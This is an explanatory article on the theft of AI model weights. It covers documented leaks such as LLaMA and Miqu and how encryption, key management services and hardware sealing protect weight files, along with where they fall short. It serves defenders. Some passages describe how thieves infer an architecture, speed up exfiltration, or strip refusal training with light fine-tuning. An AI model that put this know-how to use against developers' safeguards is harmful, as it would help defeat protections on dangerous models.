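# Model weight theft and the limits of encrypting a model

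## What are model weights, and why can a thief use a stolen copy?

Model weight theft is the unauthorised copying of the numbers that make a trained AI model work. An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding agents consists of a fairly short program and an enormous table of numbers. An automated process called training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the program does well on examples. The finished numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. They are stored in ordinary files, and someone who copies those files can usually run the model on other machines without the developer's help or knowledge.

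Developers guard the files accordingly. Jason Clinton, chief information security officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that protecting one terabyte-sized file took up almost half of his time. A standard protection is encryption, which scrambles a file so that only someone with a secret key can read it. But the weights must be readable at some point because of how a model computes, and how far encryption can help depends on when and where that happens.

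### From numbers to answers

The basic operation is small enough to do by hand. A unit of the network takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with one more learned number (the bias, which people usually count among the weights), and passes the sum through a fixed function f. With two inputs:

$$y = f(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b)$$

Let f turn negative numbers into zero and leave other numbers unchanged. With weights of 0.5 and −2 and a bias of 1, the inputs 4 and 1 give 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. If only the second weight changes, to +2, the same formula and inputs give 5.

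A layer of the network runs thousands of such units side by side. Together they compute y = f(Wx + b), where Wx is a single matrix multiplication and W is a grid with one weight for each pair of input and output. A grid that turns 10,000 numbers into 10,000 others has 100 million weights. A model with a hundred layers and a dozen grids of that size in each layer has 120 billion.

A model's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how wide they are, and which operations it performs, and in what order. The architecture is useless by itself, because a model with random numbers for weights produces gibberish.

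Inference is the running of a model after training has finished. For a language model, it works roughly as follows. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a row of numbers for each one. Those numbers pass through the model's layers, and the last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The weights stay fixed throughout. The research organisation RAND (2024), in its study of how to secure weights, estimates that there are about four tokens for every three words, so a 750-word answer takes about a thousand rounds.

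Weights are worth stealing in large part because training a model costs far more than running it, and a thief pays only to run it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an inference cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. These are 2024 figures for old models, but the ratio matters more than the exact amounts. At that inference cost, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

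Inference also requires somebody to hold the weights in readable form. To multiply a weight of 0.5 by an input of 4, a chip needs the value 0.5. Encryption turns plaintext (data in readable form) into ciphertext, whose bits look random. If the chip multiplied by the ciphertext instead, it would get an arbitrary result, and the error would compound through the remaining layers. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the server copies the weights into the memory of its AI chips when the service starts, keeps them there while the service runs, and reads them on every pass.

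Some cryptographic methods can run a model without decrypting its weights. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and secure multi-party computation divides the work among several machines, none of which holds the whole secret. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) reports that these methods take orders of magnitude more time and resources than ordinary inference, too much for real-time or large-scale use of a language model. In practice, then, both the developer and a thief need the decrypted weights to serve customers.

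### How large the file is, and what can hold it

The size of a weight file follows from two numbers:

$$\text{size in bytes} = \frac{\text{number of weights} \times \text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

Leading developers mostly don't disclose their models' parameter counts, and RAND says only that frontier models need "terabytes" of storage. A model with one trillion weights is a convenient example. Models run on GPUs, processors that do very many multiplications at once, and each GPU has its own fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). For quick inference, the whole model should fit in the combined memory of the GPUs that run it.

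| Bits per weight | Size of one trillion weights | Hardware whose GPU memory can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | Two servers of eight Nvidia H200 GPUs (2,256 GB together), or one server of eight newer GPUs with 288 GB each (2,304 GB) |
| 8 | 1 TB | One server of eight H200 GPUs (1,128 GB) |
| 4 | 500 GB | One server of eight older H100 GPUs (640 GB) |

The table uses advertised memory capacities, and in some cases the model barely fits. The GPUs must also store intermediate results for each conversation in progress, so an operator with many simultaneous users needs more machines than the table shows. A thief who is the only user can manage with less, since a server with enough ordinary memory can run the model without any GPU, though very slowly. Manufacturers sell all of this equipment commercially, and cloud companies rent it out by the hour.

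Quantisation reduces the 16 bits used for each weight to 8 or 4 by rounding the weight to the nearest of a smaller set of values. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. To fit those 16 values to the range of the weights, the software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale factor with each block. A 16-bit factor for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so in practice a 4-bit copy of a trillion-weight model takes up about 560 GB rather than 500, which still fits in the H100 server.

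How much the rounding reduces quality depends on the model, the method and the task. An 8-bit copy generally scores about as well as the original on standard tests. A good 4-bit copy is slightly worse, most noticeably on long chains of reasoning, where small errors can accumulate, and in small models, which have less spare capacity. Below four bits, quality usually drops quickly. Some developers now train models to run at 8 or 4 bits, in which case the small file is the original and a thief who takes it loses no quality.

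The large size of frontier models also helps the defender, according to RAND, because it makes exfiltration (copying data out of the systems meant to hold it) easier to notice and block. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 2 TB take about four and a half hours and 500 GB take a little over one. If the defender caps outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, the same transfers take about 18 days and four and a half days. That gives a security team time to notice the transfer if it is monitoring for one. But a thief who manages to compress the weights fourfold before sending them cuts the transfer time to a quarter at either speed, and anyone who can carry a portable drive into the building can bypass the network limit.

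There is also more than one file to guard. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at different moments. Engineers make compressed copies that are cheaper to run, administrators make backups, and teams that specialise a model produce adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a larger model. A stored file from which someone can run or rebuild a model is called an artifact. Protecting the main file achieves little if a thief can copy a backup instead.

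### What a thief needs besides the weights

RAND names only computing power for inference and knowledge of the architecture as prerequisites for abusing stolen weights. In practice, a thief also needs a tokenizer and some serving software.

RAND considers a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights. The architecture is a small amount of information that an engineer can memorize, and far more employees need to know it, including the researchers who improve the model and the engineers who make it run faster. A thief who lacks a description of the architecture can often work it out from the stolen file. Common file formats label every grid of weights with a name and its dimensions, so a list of the contents reveals most of the architecture. Counting the labels gives the number of layers, and the dimensions of the table that turns tokens into numbers give the size of the vocabulary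 and the width of the network.

A thief may be able to use stolen weights even if the bytes have no labels. Jain and colleagues argue that someone with only a raw capture of GPU memory can infer where each layer begins and what shape its grids have, because standard software lays the weights out in large, unbroken and regular blocks. Some design choices can't be inferred from the shapes, such as the exact function f or how the model keeps track of word order. But there are only a few usual candidates, and they are easy to test because a wrong guess tends to produce nonsense instead of fluent text.

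The tokenizer is the table that matches pieces of text to numbers. It takes up a few megabytes and is commonly stored in the same folder as the weights, and some developers publish theirs so that customers can count tokens before paying for them. A thief who had the weights but not the tokenizer would face something like a substitution cipher with a hundred thousand symbols. Solving it would be tedious but probably possible, because the stolen weights are a working model of the language and would help. Chat models also expect their input in a particular layout, which a thief can look up or find by trial and error.

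The software needed to serve a model is largely free. PyTorch and vLLM, which Jain and colleagues built their system into, are open source and run many published architectures without modification. If the architecture is unpublished, someone has to write the missing parts, which takes skill but far less work than training the model.

The thief still has to pay for chips. Jain and colleagues write that a competitor could serve a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost", which is fair as a description of what the weights cost the thief. But GPUs and electricity cost a thief as much as anyone else, and serving millions of people costs far more than renting one server. An intelligence agency or a criminal group that wants the model for its own use needs only hardware at the small end of that range.

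A thief who steals only the weights does not get the training data (RAND repeats a rumour of more than 10 terabytes for GPT-4), the methods and code that turned the data into a model, or the people who know why earlier attempts failed. The thief can run the model and adjust it, but is not much closer to being able to build its successor. When the developer releases a better version, the thief must break in again to get it.

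People disagree about how far this limits the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead, on prominent benchmarks, of the leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. By those estimates, stealing a frontier model gives a thief less than a year's advantage over what is available for free. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, went further in the same VentureBeat article as Clinton. He said it was "too late" to worry about leaks, because capable weights were already public and people knew how to train more.

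Clinton conceded that the open models of 2023 did not pose the biggest risks, but was concerned about the models that would follow. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, was also worried about future models, and thought it plausible that models would matter to national security within two years. The disagreement is about how much someone holding the best closed model could do before open models catch up. A lead of some months hardly matters if the model is a somewhat better writing assistant, but it may be enough to do serious harm if the model can find serious flaws in widely used software faster than the software's owners can repair them.

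### The leaks so far

Three cases between 2022 and 2024 show how quickly a leaked model passes into general use.

NovelAI is a subscription service for AI-assisted stories and pictures, run by the American company Anlatan. It launched its image generator on 3 October 2022, and a breach on 6 October leaked source code and model weights. *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a Japanese-language page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a complaint that Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November about "leaked checkpoint" files for NovelAI. Somebody was distributing them through a Colab notebook, a web page from which visitors can run code on Google's machines. Within six weeks of the breach, then, a stranger needed little more than a browser to use the model. This was easier because NovelAI had adapted its image model from Stable Diffusion, a public model for which people already had the software.

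The weights of Meta's LLaMA language models leaked in March 2023 with no reported break-in. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) recounts that Meta had offered them to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial licence. Every approved applicant received readable files and could pass them on. About a week after Meta announced the models, a copy was circulating on public file-sharing networks. About a week later, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. This was possible because the model's seven billion weights take up only about 3.5 GB at 4 bits each, as calculated above. That July, Meta openly released the weights of Llama 2.

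The third case also involved Llama 2. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter language model on Hugging Face, and a link appeared the same day on the message board 4chan. According to the download page, the model took prompts in the same format as the models of Mistral, a French AI company, and people began to guess where it came from. Within days, VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The leaked file was a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2.

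By the time Mensch confirmed the leak, outsiders had already run, tested and converted the model. According to The Decoder, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly released model, in most early community tests and trailed only GPT-4 on one benchmark. These informal tests deserve some caution, but they are decent evidence that a compressed copy can be well worth having. One user also published an "unquantised" version, with the weights expanded back to a wider format. The expansion cannot restore the precision lost to rounding, but it makes the model easier to retrain with ordinary tools.

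A 2024 RAND study counted at least one and perhaps two cases in which a leading model had leaked permanently, citing press reports on LLaMA and Miqu. Neither case looks much like a break-in. Meta and Mistral had given usable copies to outsiders, so even the strongest encryption on their own storage would not have prevented the leaks.

Later incidents are less well documented. In November 2026 Fireworks AI, which runs and customises models for more than 10,000 customers, confirmed that intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), in the Chinese outlet DoNews, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers.

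Fireworks suffered two intrusions in October, one through stolen internal credentials and one through an outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines. Accounts differ on which intrusion exposed the models. Claims Journal attributes the exposure to the first, while 杨 reports that the first reached only stored secrets and the second caused the wider loss of customer data. The weights were probably not the main target. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a financially motivated group carried out the first attack, and that Fireworks describes its breaches as part of a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it.

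Fireworks appears to be the only publicly confirmed exposure of weights since Miqu, and there seems to be no public confirmation that anyone has stolen the finished weights of a current frontier model. The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. The leaks of 2022 to 2024 became known because the people responsible posted the files, and a government or competitor that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep it secret.

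Several incidents reported as AI thefts or leaks were not thefts of model weights. The music generator Suno said that a November 2025 intrusion mainly involved outdated source code, according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*. Anthropic's accidental leak of Claude Code in 2026 exposed the program through which its models act as coding agents, not the models. Outsiders who gained unauthorised access to the company's Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor could use the model but did not obtain its weights (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The distillation campaigns described in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) trained new models on the answers of existing ones, which does not require the weight files.

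### Why a developer cannot undo a theft

A developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way a user can change a stolen password. Even if the developer retrains, renames or switches off its own model, the stolen copy still works exactly as it did on the day of the theft.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when a developer deliberately publishes weights, no method exists for recalling every copy. Even after the original host removes the files, people can get them from other hosts or from someone's disk. The same holds for leaked files. On 30 November 2022, eight weeks after the NovelAI breach, Anlatan was still sending takedown requests. The notice preserved by the code-hosting site GitHub (2022) lists a repository that linked to the leaked software, plus 23 forks, which are copies that other users had made. Anlatan complained that it had caught the same user twice. The repository's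 name described a version for graphics cards with little memory, so by then people were adapting the leaked software to run on cheap hardware as well as keeping copies of it.

Takedowns work only when hosts comply and can recognise the material. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations of Claude Code's leaked code removed from GitHub, but one programmer kept the code available by using AI tools to rewrite it in other programming languages. Weights can be disguised too, since quantising or lightly retraining a model changes the file's bytes and a search for exact duplicates will then miss it. A watermark, like the one in the Miqu files, may help a developer prove where a copy came from, but it does not take the copy out of circulation.

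The developer also cannot monitor or control what people do with a stolen copy. Customers normally use a closed model through the developer's servers, where the developer can scan requests for signs of misuse, block some of them, close the accounts of repeat offenders, and correct a newly discovered fault for everyone at once. None of these controls exist on a thief's machine, so RAND describes the unrestricted and unmonitored abuse of stolen weights as "eminently feasible".

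Other safeguards are part of the model. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, and because this training changes the weights, a stolen copy declines them too. But anyone who can read the weights can also change them. Further training, on a tiny scale compared with the original, can weaken or remove the refusals while preserving most of the model's abilities. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* notes that a minimal amount of harmful training data is enough to strip the safety measures from an openly released model. Filters outside the weights are even easier to defeat. Stability AI included filters against sexual imagery when it published Stable Diffusion in August 2022, but users had the weights on their own computers and easily bypassed the filters.

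An unannounced theft gives fewer people the model than a public leak would, which limits the harm. But a developer that doesn't notice the theft can't warn others or prepare for misuse. Nearly all useful protective measures therefore have to be taken before the thief has readable weights.

### Encryption, trusted hardware and the three states of data

Encryption reversibly scrambles data using a key, a short string of random bits (often 256). Good designs assume that the attacker knows everything about the method except the key. Decrypting with the right key restores every bit of the original, so encryption, unlike quantisation, does not reduce the model's quality.

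Security engineers distinguish three states of data because each needs its own protection. Data at rest is stored on a disk or backup tape; for a model, this means the checkpoint and every other artifact. Data in transit is moving between machines, or between parts of one machine, as when a server fetches the weights from storage and passes them to its GPUs. Data in use is what a processor is currently working on. Ordinary encryption protects data well in the first two states, but the processor needs plaintext in the third, and a model that serves customers around the clock is always in use.

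A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect data in that third state. It is a hardware-isolated part of a machine whose memory the machine's own operator is not supposed to be able to read, even with full administrative control. Running programs inside a TEE is called confidential computing, and Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support it. The computation still uses plaintext data, but the hardware restricts who can access it.

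Attestation lets a remote party tell a real TEE running the right program from an impostor. The hardware produces a signed report containing a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software loaded in the TEE. This hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. A developer can compare the measurement with the expected value before sending the machine any secrets.

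A threat model specifies which attackers a protection is meant to stop and what kinds of access they have. RAND's work on weights considers attackers up to and including the high-priority operations of nation-states. Jain and colleagues use a narrower threat model for their defence, which scatters the weights around GPU memory. They trust the model provider's serving software and the GPU drivers, but not the surrounding hardware, the network or the data centre's other customers. They exclude attackers who take over the server's operating system, and write that such an attacker could defeat any defence of this type.

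## What does encryption change for someone who steals the file?

A thief who copies a properly encrypted weight file gets random-looking bytes that can't be turned back into a model without a 32-byte key. The developer's own servers also need that key, so how well the encryption works in practice depends mostly on where the developer keeps the key.

### How AES-GCM scrambles the weights

AES-GCM is a common choice for this job, and Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* recommends it with a 256-bit key. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is a block cipher, which uses a key to turn any 128-bit block into another that nobody without the key can predict. GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) is a procedure for using AES on data longer than one block. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) specified it for the American standards agency NIST.

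The weights themselves never pass through AES. The software picks a nonce, a value that it must use only once with a given key, normally 96 bits long. (The standard calls it an initialization vector.) It adds a 32-bit counter to fill out a block, encrypts that block with AES, raises the counter by one and encrypts again. The outputs form a long stream of random-looking bits, the keystream. The software then combines the keystream with the file by XOR, an operation that gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ:

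$$C_i = P_i \oplus \mathrm{AES}_K(N \,\|\, i+1)$$

Here P_i is the i-th block of the file, C_i the matching block of ciphertext, K the key and N the nonce, and ‖ means "followed by". If four bits of a weight are 1011 and the keystream at that point is 0110, the ciphertext is 1101. XORing 1101 with 0110 gives 1011 again, so decryption is the same operation as encryption.

The ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, so the thief learns the size of the file and can estimate the number of weights. But the thief has to move every byte of it, because quantising the weights requires reading them and random-looking data doesn't compress.

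Guessing the key is hopeless. There are 2^256 possible keys, or about 10^77. A billion computers that each tried a trillion keys a second would need about 2 × 10^48 years on average to find the right one, and the universe is 1.4 × 10^10 years old. A thief would need a flaw in AES that made most of the guessing unnecessary. One contributor to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-38D* (2021) noted that nobody had successfully attacked the full cipher. The same contributor listed an attack that recovered a complete AES key from a network server through timing, but that attack exploited the way a program ran AES. (A thief can also keep the file and hope that better methods turn up.)

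The estimate assumes a key chosen at random, which Dworkin's specification requires. If an engineer derives the key from a password instead, the thief can guess passwords rather than keys. There are only about 200 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters, and one of those imaginary computers could try them all in a fifth of a second. Good software deliberately makes it slow to derive a key from a password, which helps, but not enough to make a weak password safe.

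### What the tag adds

Counter-based encryption hides data well but doesn't stop people from changing it. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. In the usual number formats, one bit of each weight is its sign, so a saboteur who can write to the storage and knows the file's layout can change a weight from −2 to +2 without the key. In the earlier two-input example, that change raised the output from 1 to 5.

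GCM therefore also produces an authentication tag, usually 128 bits long. The software encrypts a block of zeros to get a secret number H, and uses it to compute a kind of checksum over the ciphertext blocks X_1 to X_m:

$$S = X_1 H^m \oplus X_2 H^{m-1} \oplus \dots \oplus X_m H$$

The multiplication is defined so that every result is one block long. XORing S with one more block of keystream gives the tag. When software loads the file, it recomputes the tag. If the result doesn't match the stored tag, the specification requires the software to return an error instead of the plaintext.

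A randomly guessed 128-bit tag is correct with probability 2^−128. Dworkin describes a more effective forgery that succeeds with probability about n/2^t, where n is the number of blocks in the message and t is the tag length in bits. For the largest message GCM allows, n is about 2^32, so the chance is about 2^−96, which is still negligible. With a 64-bit tag, the chance would be about one in four billion per attempt, which is worrying if an attacker can try repeatedly. According to NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), the coming revision of the standard will drop tags shorter than 96 bits.

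None of this slows down a thief who only wants to read the weights. The tag protects the people who load the model, but an older version with its own valid tag will also pass the check, so a saboteur may be able to swap it in unless the loader separately checks the version.

### Splitting a 1 TB model, and the danger of a repeated nonce

A single GCM message can hold at most 2^39 − 256 bits, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB. The limit comes from the 32-bit counter, which can number about four billion 16-byte blocks. After that, the counter would repeat and produce the same keystream again.

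A 1 TB model (10^12 bytes) is 14.55 times the limit, so the developer must encrypt it in at least 15 pieces. Some software defines 1 TB as 2^40 bytes, which requires at least 17 pieces because 16 would fall 512 bytes short. Each piece has its own 12-byte nonce and 16-byte tag, which add 420 bytes to a file of 15 pieces.

In practice, smaller pieces are better. A loader should check a piece's tag before using any of the piece, and it has to read the whole piece to do that. With 1 GB pieces, there are a thousand tags, the overhead is still only 28 kB, and many processors can work in parallel.

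Once the file is split, each tag covers only its own piece, so if a saboteur swaps two pieces along with their nonces and tags, both still verify. GCM can include unencrypted data in the tag calculation, so the developer can bind each piece to a model name, version, piece number and total number of pieces. NIST has proposed a wider variant, wGCM, with a 64-bit block counter and larger data limits, which might make splitting unnecessary. As of June 2026, NIST had not yet written a draft.

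Nonces matter more than they seem to. Suppose that a program encrypts two files with the same key and the same nonce. Both get the same keystream, and a thief who XORs the two ciphertexts together cancels it out:

$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = P_1 \oplus P_2$$

If two files were encrypted with the same keystream, a thief who steals both and already has an unencrypted copy of one can recover the other without the key. This could easily happen with models. A company might encrypt both a public model and its private, retrained version this way, and a thief who downloaded the public one could then read the private one. If both checkpoints are secret, the thief learns only where they differ, which is less useful but still a leak.

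Dworkin also warns that an attacker can probably work out the hash subkey H from a repeated nonce and then forge authentication tags at will. He calls nonce uniqueness "almost as important as the secrecy of the key". The standard allows at most a 2^−32 chance of a repeat over a key's lifetime, and it caps encryptions per key at 2^32 when nonces are random.

The chance that two of 15 random 96-bit nonces match is negligible. Repeats come from bugs, such as a program restarting its counter after a power cut, or a thousand training machines sharing a key and all counting from zero. Generating a new key each time the data is written, as Google Cloud advises, removes most of this risk, because a nonce only has to be unique under its own key.

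### Envelope encryption

New keys for every file soon add up to a lot of keys. Envelope encryption keeps them manageable by encrypting keys with other keys. For the 1 TB model, it works as follows:

1. A machine that holds the readable weights generates a random 32-byte data-encryption key (DEK).
2. It encrypts the 15 pieces with the DEK, using a different nonce for each.
3. It sends the DEK to a key management service (KMS), a system that holds keys and uses or releases them only under a set policy. The KMS encrypts the DEK under a second key, the key-encryption key (KEK), and returns the result, which is the wrapped DEK.
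4. The machine stores the wrapped DEK next to the ciphertext and erases the plaintext DEK from its memory. AWS's *data keys* advises doing this as soon as possible.

The KEK never leaves the KMS, so to load the model, a server sends the wrapped DEK to the KMS, gets the plaintext DEK back, and decrypts the pieces itself.

With envelope encryption, the KMS encrypts only the 32-byte DEK. Google Cloud's KMS accepts at most 64 KiB per request, so if it encrypted the weights directly, a server would need about 15 million requests each time it loaded a 1 TB model.

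Storing the wrapped DEK beside the ciphertext looks careless, like taping a key to the safe, but the wrapped DEK is itself ciphertext, and guessing the KEK is as hopeless as guessing the DEK. The thief needs the cooperation of the KMS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the change well: the condition for decrypting is no longer "knowing the key" but having authorisation under the KMS's policy. (How the KMS decides which machines to trust is a subject of its own.)

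This arrangement also lets the developer come close to revoking a stolen copy, as long as the thief has not yet obtained the DEK. If the developer wraps the DEK under a new KEK and destroys the old KEK, the thief's wrapped DEK becomes useless. But the same DEK still decrypts the stolen ciphertext, so a thief who comes back and gets the newly wrapped DEK unwrapped can read the old copy. A cautious developer would also re-encrypt the weights under a new DEK and delete every copy of the old one.

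"Encrypted at rest" can mean much weaker protection than this. Google Cloud also uses envelope encryption by default for everything its customers store, but its storage service decrypts files for any user with permission to read them. Someone who steals a disk from the data centre gets ciphertext, while someone who downloads the file with the stolen login of an employee who has that permission gets readable weights. To leave the second thief with only ciphertext too, the developer has to encrypt the weights before uploading them and put the DEK behind a separate permission.

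### Sealing a key to a chip

Sealing locks a key to a particular machine instead of a remote service. Intel (2016) explains how this works in SGX, its technology for running programs in isolated areas of a processor called enclaves. The factory burns a set of secret keys into each processor, including one that Intel doesn't know. When a program in an enclave wants to store a secret, the processor derives a seal key from the burned-in key and the program's identity. The program encrypts the secret with the seal key and can then store the result on an ordinary disk. The same program on the same chip can derive the seal key again later, but a different program or chip would derive a different key.

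The developer can identify the program by its measurement, which is a hash of the loaded software, or by its publisher's signature. The measurement is stricter, but every update changes the hash and locks the new version out. The signature keeps working after updates, but it also lets other programs from the same publisher unseal the secret, possibly including an old version with a known flaw. SGX has version numbers that can shut out old releases if the developer raises them.

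Many servers and laptops do something similar with a TPM, a small security component separate from the main program. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a register in the TPM:

$$R_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{SHA256}(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{hash of the next component})$$

Software can extend a register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on everything the machine has measured and the order of the measurements. The TPM can withhold a sealed key unless the registers have the expected values.

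The example in Intel's tutorial on encrypted disks checks only one register, which covers the machine's firmware (the built-in software that starts it) but not the operating system, so an attacker who replaces the operating system would pass the check. The tutorial also warns that a firmware update can lock the owner out of their data. Its solution is to let the owner sign a list of acceptable register values in advance, but the owner must then protect the signing key as well.

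If the key is stored in readable form in a configuration file on the same disk, anyone who copies the disk gets both the ciphertext and the key. The encryption then stops only a thief who takes the encrypted file without the configuration file. This setup is more common than it should be, because a server has to be able to restart when nobody is there to type a password, and a file is the easiest place to put the key.

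Both wrapping and sealing fix that, but they have different weaknesses. A KMS can log every request and refuse suspicious ones, but the server needs a network connection to get its key, and an attacker who gains control of the KMS's policy can unwrap every key it governs. A sealed key works offline and exposes only one machine's copy, but if a thief carries the machine away, nobody can block or detect the unsealing. Sealing also works poorly in large clouds because, as Andrade, Silva and Correia point out in *I Can’t Escape Myself*, a sealed secret is tied to the processor that sealed it, and cloud customers don't choose which processor runs their code. A developer with thousands of interchangeable servers would need a separately sealed copy of the DEK for each one, so large operators have good reason to use a KMS that checks each server's hardware and software before releasing the key.

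### Four thieves

The same stolen terabyte can be worthless or complete depending on what else the thief has.

| What the thief holds | What is missing | What the thief must do next |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext only | The DEK | Find a readable copy of the DEK or the weights, or get the KMS to unwrap the DEK |
| Ciphertext and a sealed DEK | The chip that can unseal it | Steal or break into that particular machine |
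| Ciphertext, a sealed DEK and the sealing machine | A way past the approved software | Attack the startup process, the running software or the chip |
| Ciphertext and the plaintext DEK | Nothing | Decrypt the file on any computer |

The sealed DEK alone doesn't help a thief read the weights because it is also encrypted, though it may reveal which machine to attack.

A thief who also has the machine is much better placed to get the key, though how much better depends on how carefully the developer sealed it. If the key is sealed to the TPM with no condition on the software, Intel's tutorial notes that an attacker may be able to start the machine from another disk and request the key from the TPM. This fails if the TPM checks all the important software. The thief must then start the approved software, let it unseal the key, and look for a flaw that exposes the machine's memory. With an ordinary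 encrypted disk, someone with administrative access doesn't need such a flaw, because the running system has the disk key in memory and can print it out. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent an administrator from reading the key this way.

A thief who steals the whole machine may not need to extract anything from it. If the machine starts on its own and accepts queries from anyone who connects, the thief has a working model, though only one copy, on that hardware. The thief can also take their time, because an offline machine sends no alerts.

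A thief who has the encrypted file and obtains the plaintext DEK can complete the theft within minutes. The DEK is also much easier to steal than the file. At ten megabits per second, 1 TB of ciphertext takes about nine days to transfer, while the 32-byte DEK takes about 26 microseconds and can be written on a scrap of paper as 64 characters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that developers can keep encrypted weights in less secure storage than the environment that decrypts them. That is reasonable if the keys are safe, but a developer that stops guarding the ciphertext loses the protection of the file's size. Once the ciphertext has been stolen, a leak of the DEK is as bad as a leak of the whole model.

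### CryptoTensors, a concrete file format

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces an encrypted version of Safetensors, a popular format for storing weights. A Safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, shape, number type and file position of every tensor (a grid of weights), followed by the weights.

CryptoTensors encrypts each tensor with its own random DEK and nonce, and wraps each DEK under a master key, which serves as the KEK. It stores the wrapped DEKs, nonces and tags in the header. Encrypting the tensors separately avoids the 64 GiB limit, since each tensor is far smaller than that, and lets software load and decrypt only the tensors it needs. The encryption adds about 0.25 kB per tensor, or 178 kB for the 707 tensors of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights.

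The header stays readable so that existing tools can use it. A thief can also read most of the architecture from it, as with an unencrypted file. Ordinary Safetensors software will load the encrypted file without an error, but the model will produce nonsense.

A digital signature protects the header against tampering, and because the signed header contains the tags, an attacker can't swap two tensors unnoticed. The header also specifies where the loader can find the public key to check the signature. The loader must verify that key independently of the file, or an attacker could replace the whole file and sign it with their own key.

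The header can also contain two sets of access rules. The key service enforces one set before it releases the master key. The loader on the user's machine checks the other, which offers little protection against a thief, who can use a modified loader that skips the check. The format also allows the header to point to a master key in a local file. Leaving that key on the same disk as the model is no safer than keeping it in a configuration file.

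Zhu and colleagues found that encryption raised the loading time for Qwen3-32B from 21 to 108 seconds in the Transformers library and from 7.6 to 112 seconds in vLLM. Once loaded, the model generated text as fast as it did without encryption. The abstract's phrase "minimal overhead" understates the fourteenfold increase in vLLM's loading time, but a two-minute load matters little for a server that then runs for weeks.

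Decryption itself took only 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds measured for one tensor of about 300 MiB. Almost all the rest was spent copying data in memory and converting it for Python, which better engineering could reduce. At these speeds, a 1 TB model would take about 22 minutes to process, including about three minutes of decryption.

The slowdown may also look worse in these tests than in real use. The models were stored on a hard disk, but 61 GiB of unencrypted files loaded in 7.6 seconds, faster than any hard disk can read, so they were almost certainly still in the computer's memory from earlier runs. A server reading from a slow disk would wait several minutes for the data whether or not the files were encrypted.

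Zhu and colleagues state that the security claim assumes a trustworthy key service, and they leave that service's protection and the distribution of keys out of scope. Their thief has the whole file but no keys, like the thief with only ciphertext in the comparison above. AES-GCM protects the file well against that thief, but the harder cases depend on the key service.

Encrypting only some of the tensors may leave a model easier to repair. Zhu and colleagues found that encrypting a tenth of the tensors in an 8-billion-weight model added only about 5% to the time needed to save it, and they suggest that developers might protect only the parts they have retrained. They measured the time and memory this saves but did not test whether a thief could repair the model. If a company retrained a public model and encrypted only the changed tensors, a thief could replace those with the public ones,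 without having to find the right key among 10^77 possibilities. The result would be a working model without the company's improvements, though further training might recover some of them. *LoREnc* (2026) describes another scheme that encrypts parts of a model. It is meant to withstand attacks that include limited retraining and mathematical reconstruction of the missing weights, but it offers only practical resistance to them, with no formal guarantee.

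### One readable copy is enough

Suppose a developer encrypts its 1 TB model correctly, with random keys, fresh nonces and a well-run KMS. An engineer then makes a 4-bit version to see whether it would be cheaper to serve. The quantisation program has to read the decrypted weights, and it writes its output unencrypted unless someone has configured it to do otherwise. The test server now holds a readable copy that is almost as good as the original, and a thief who finds it can use it without obtaining any keys or breaking AES.

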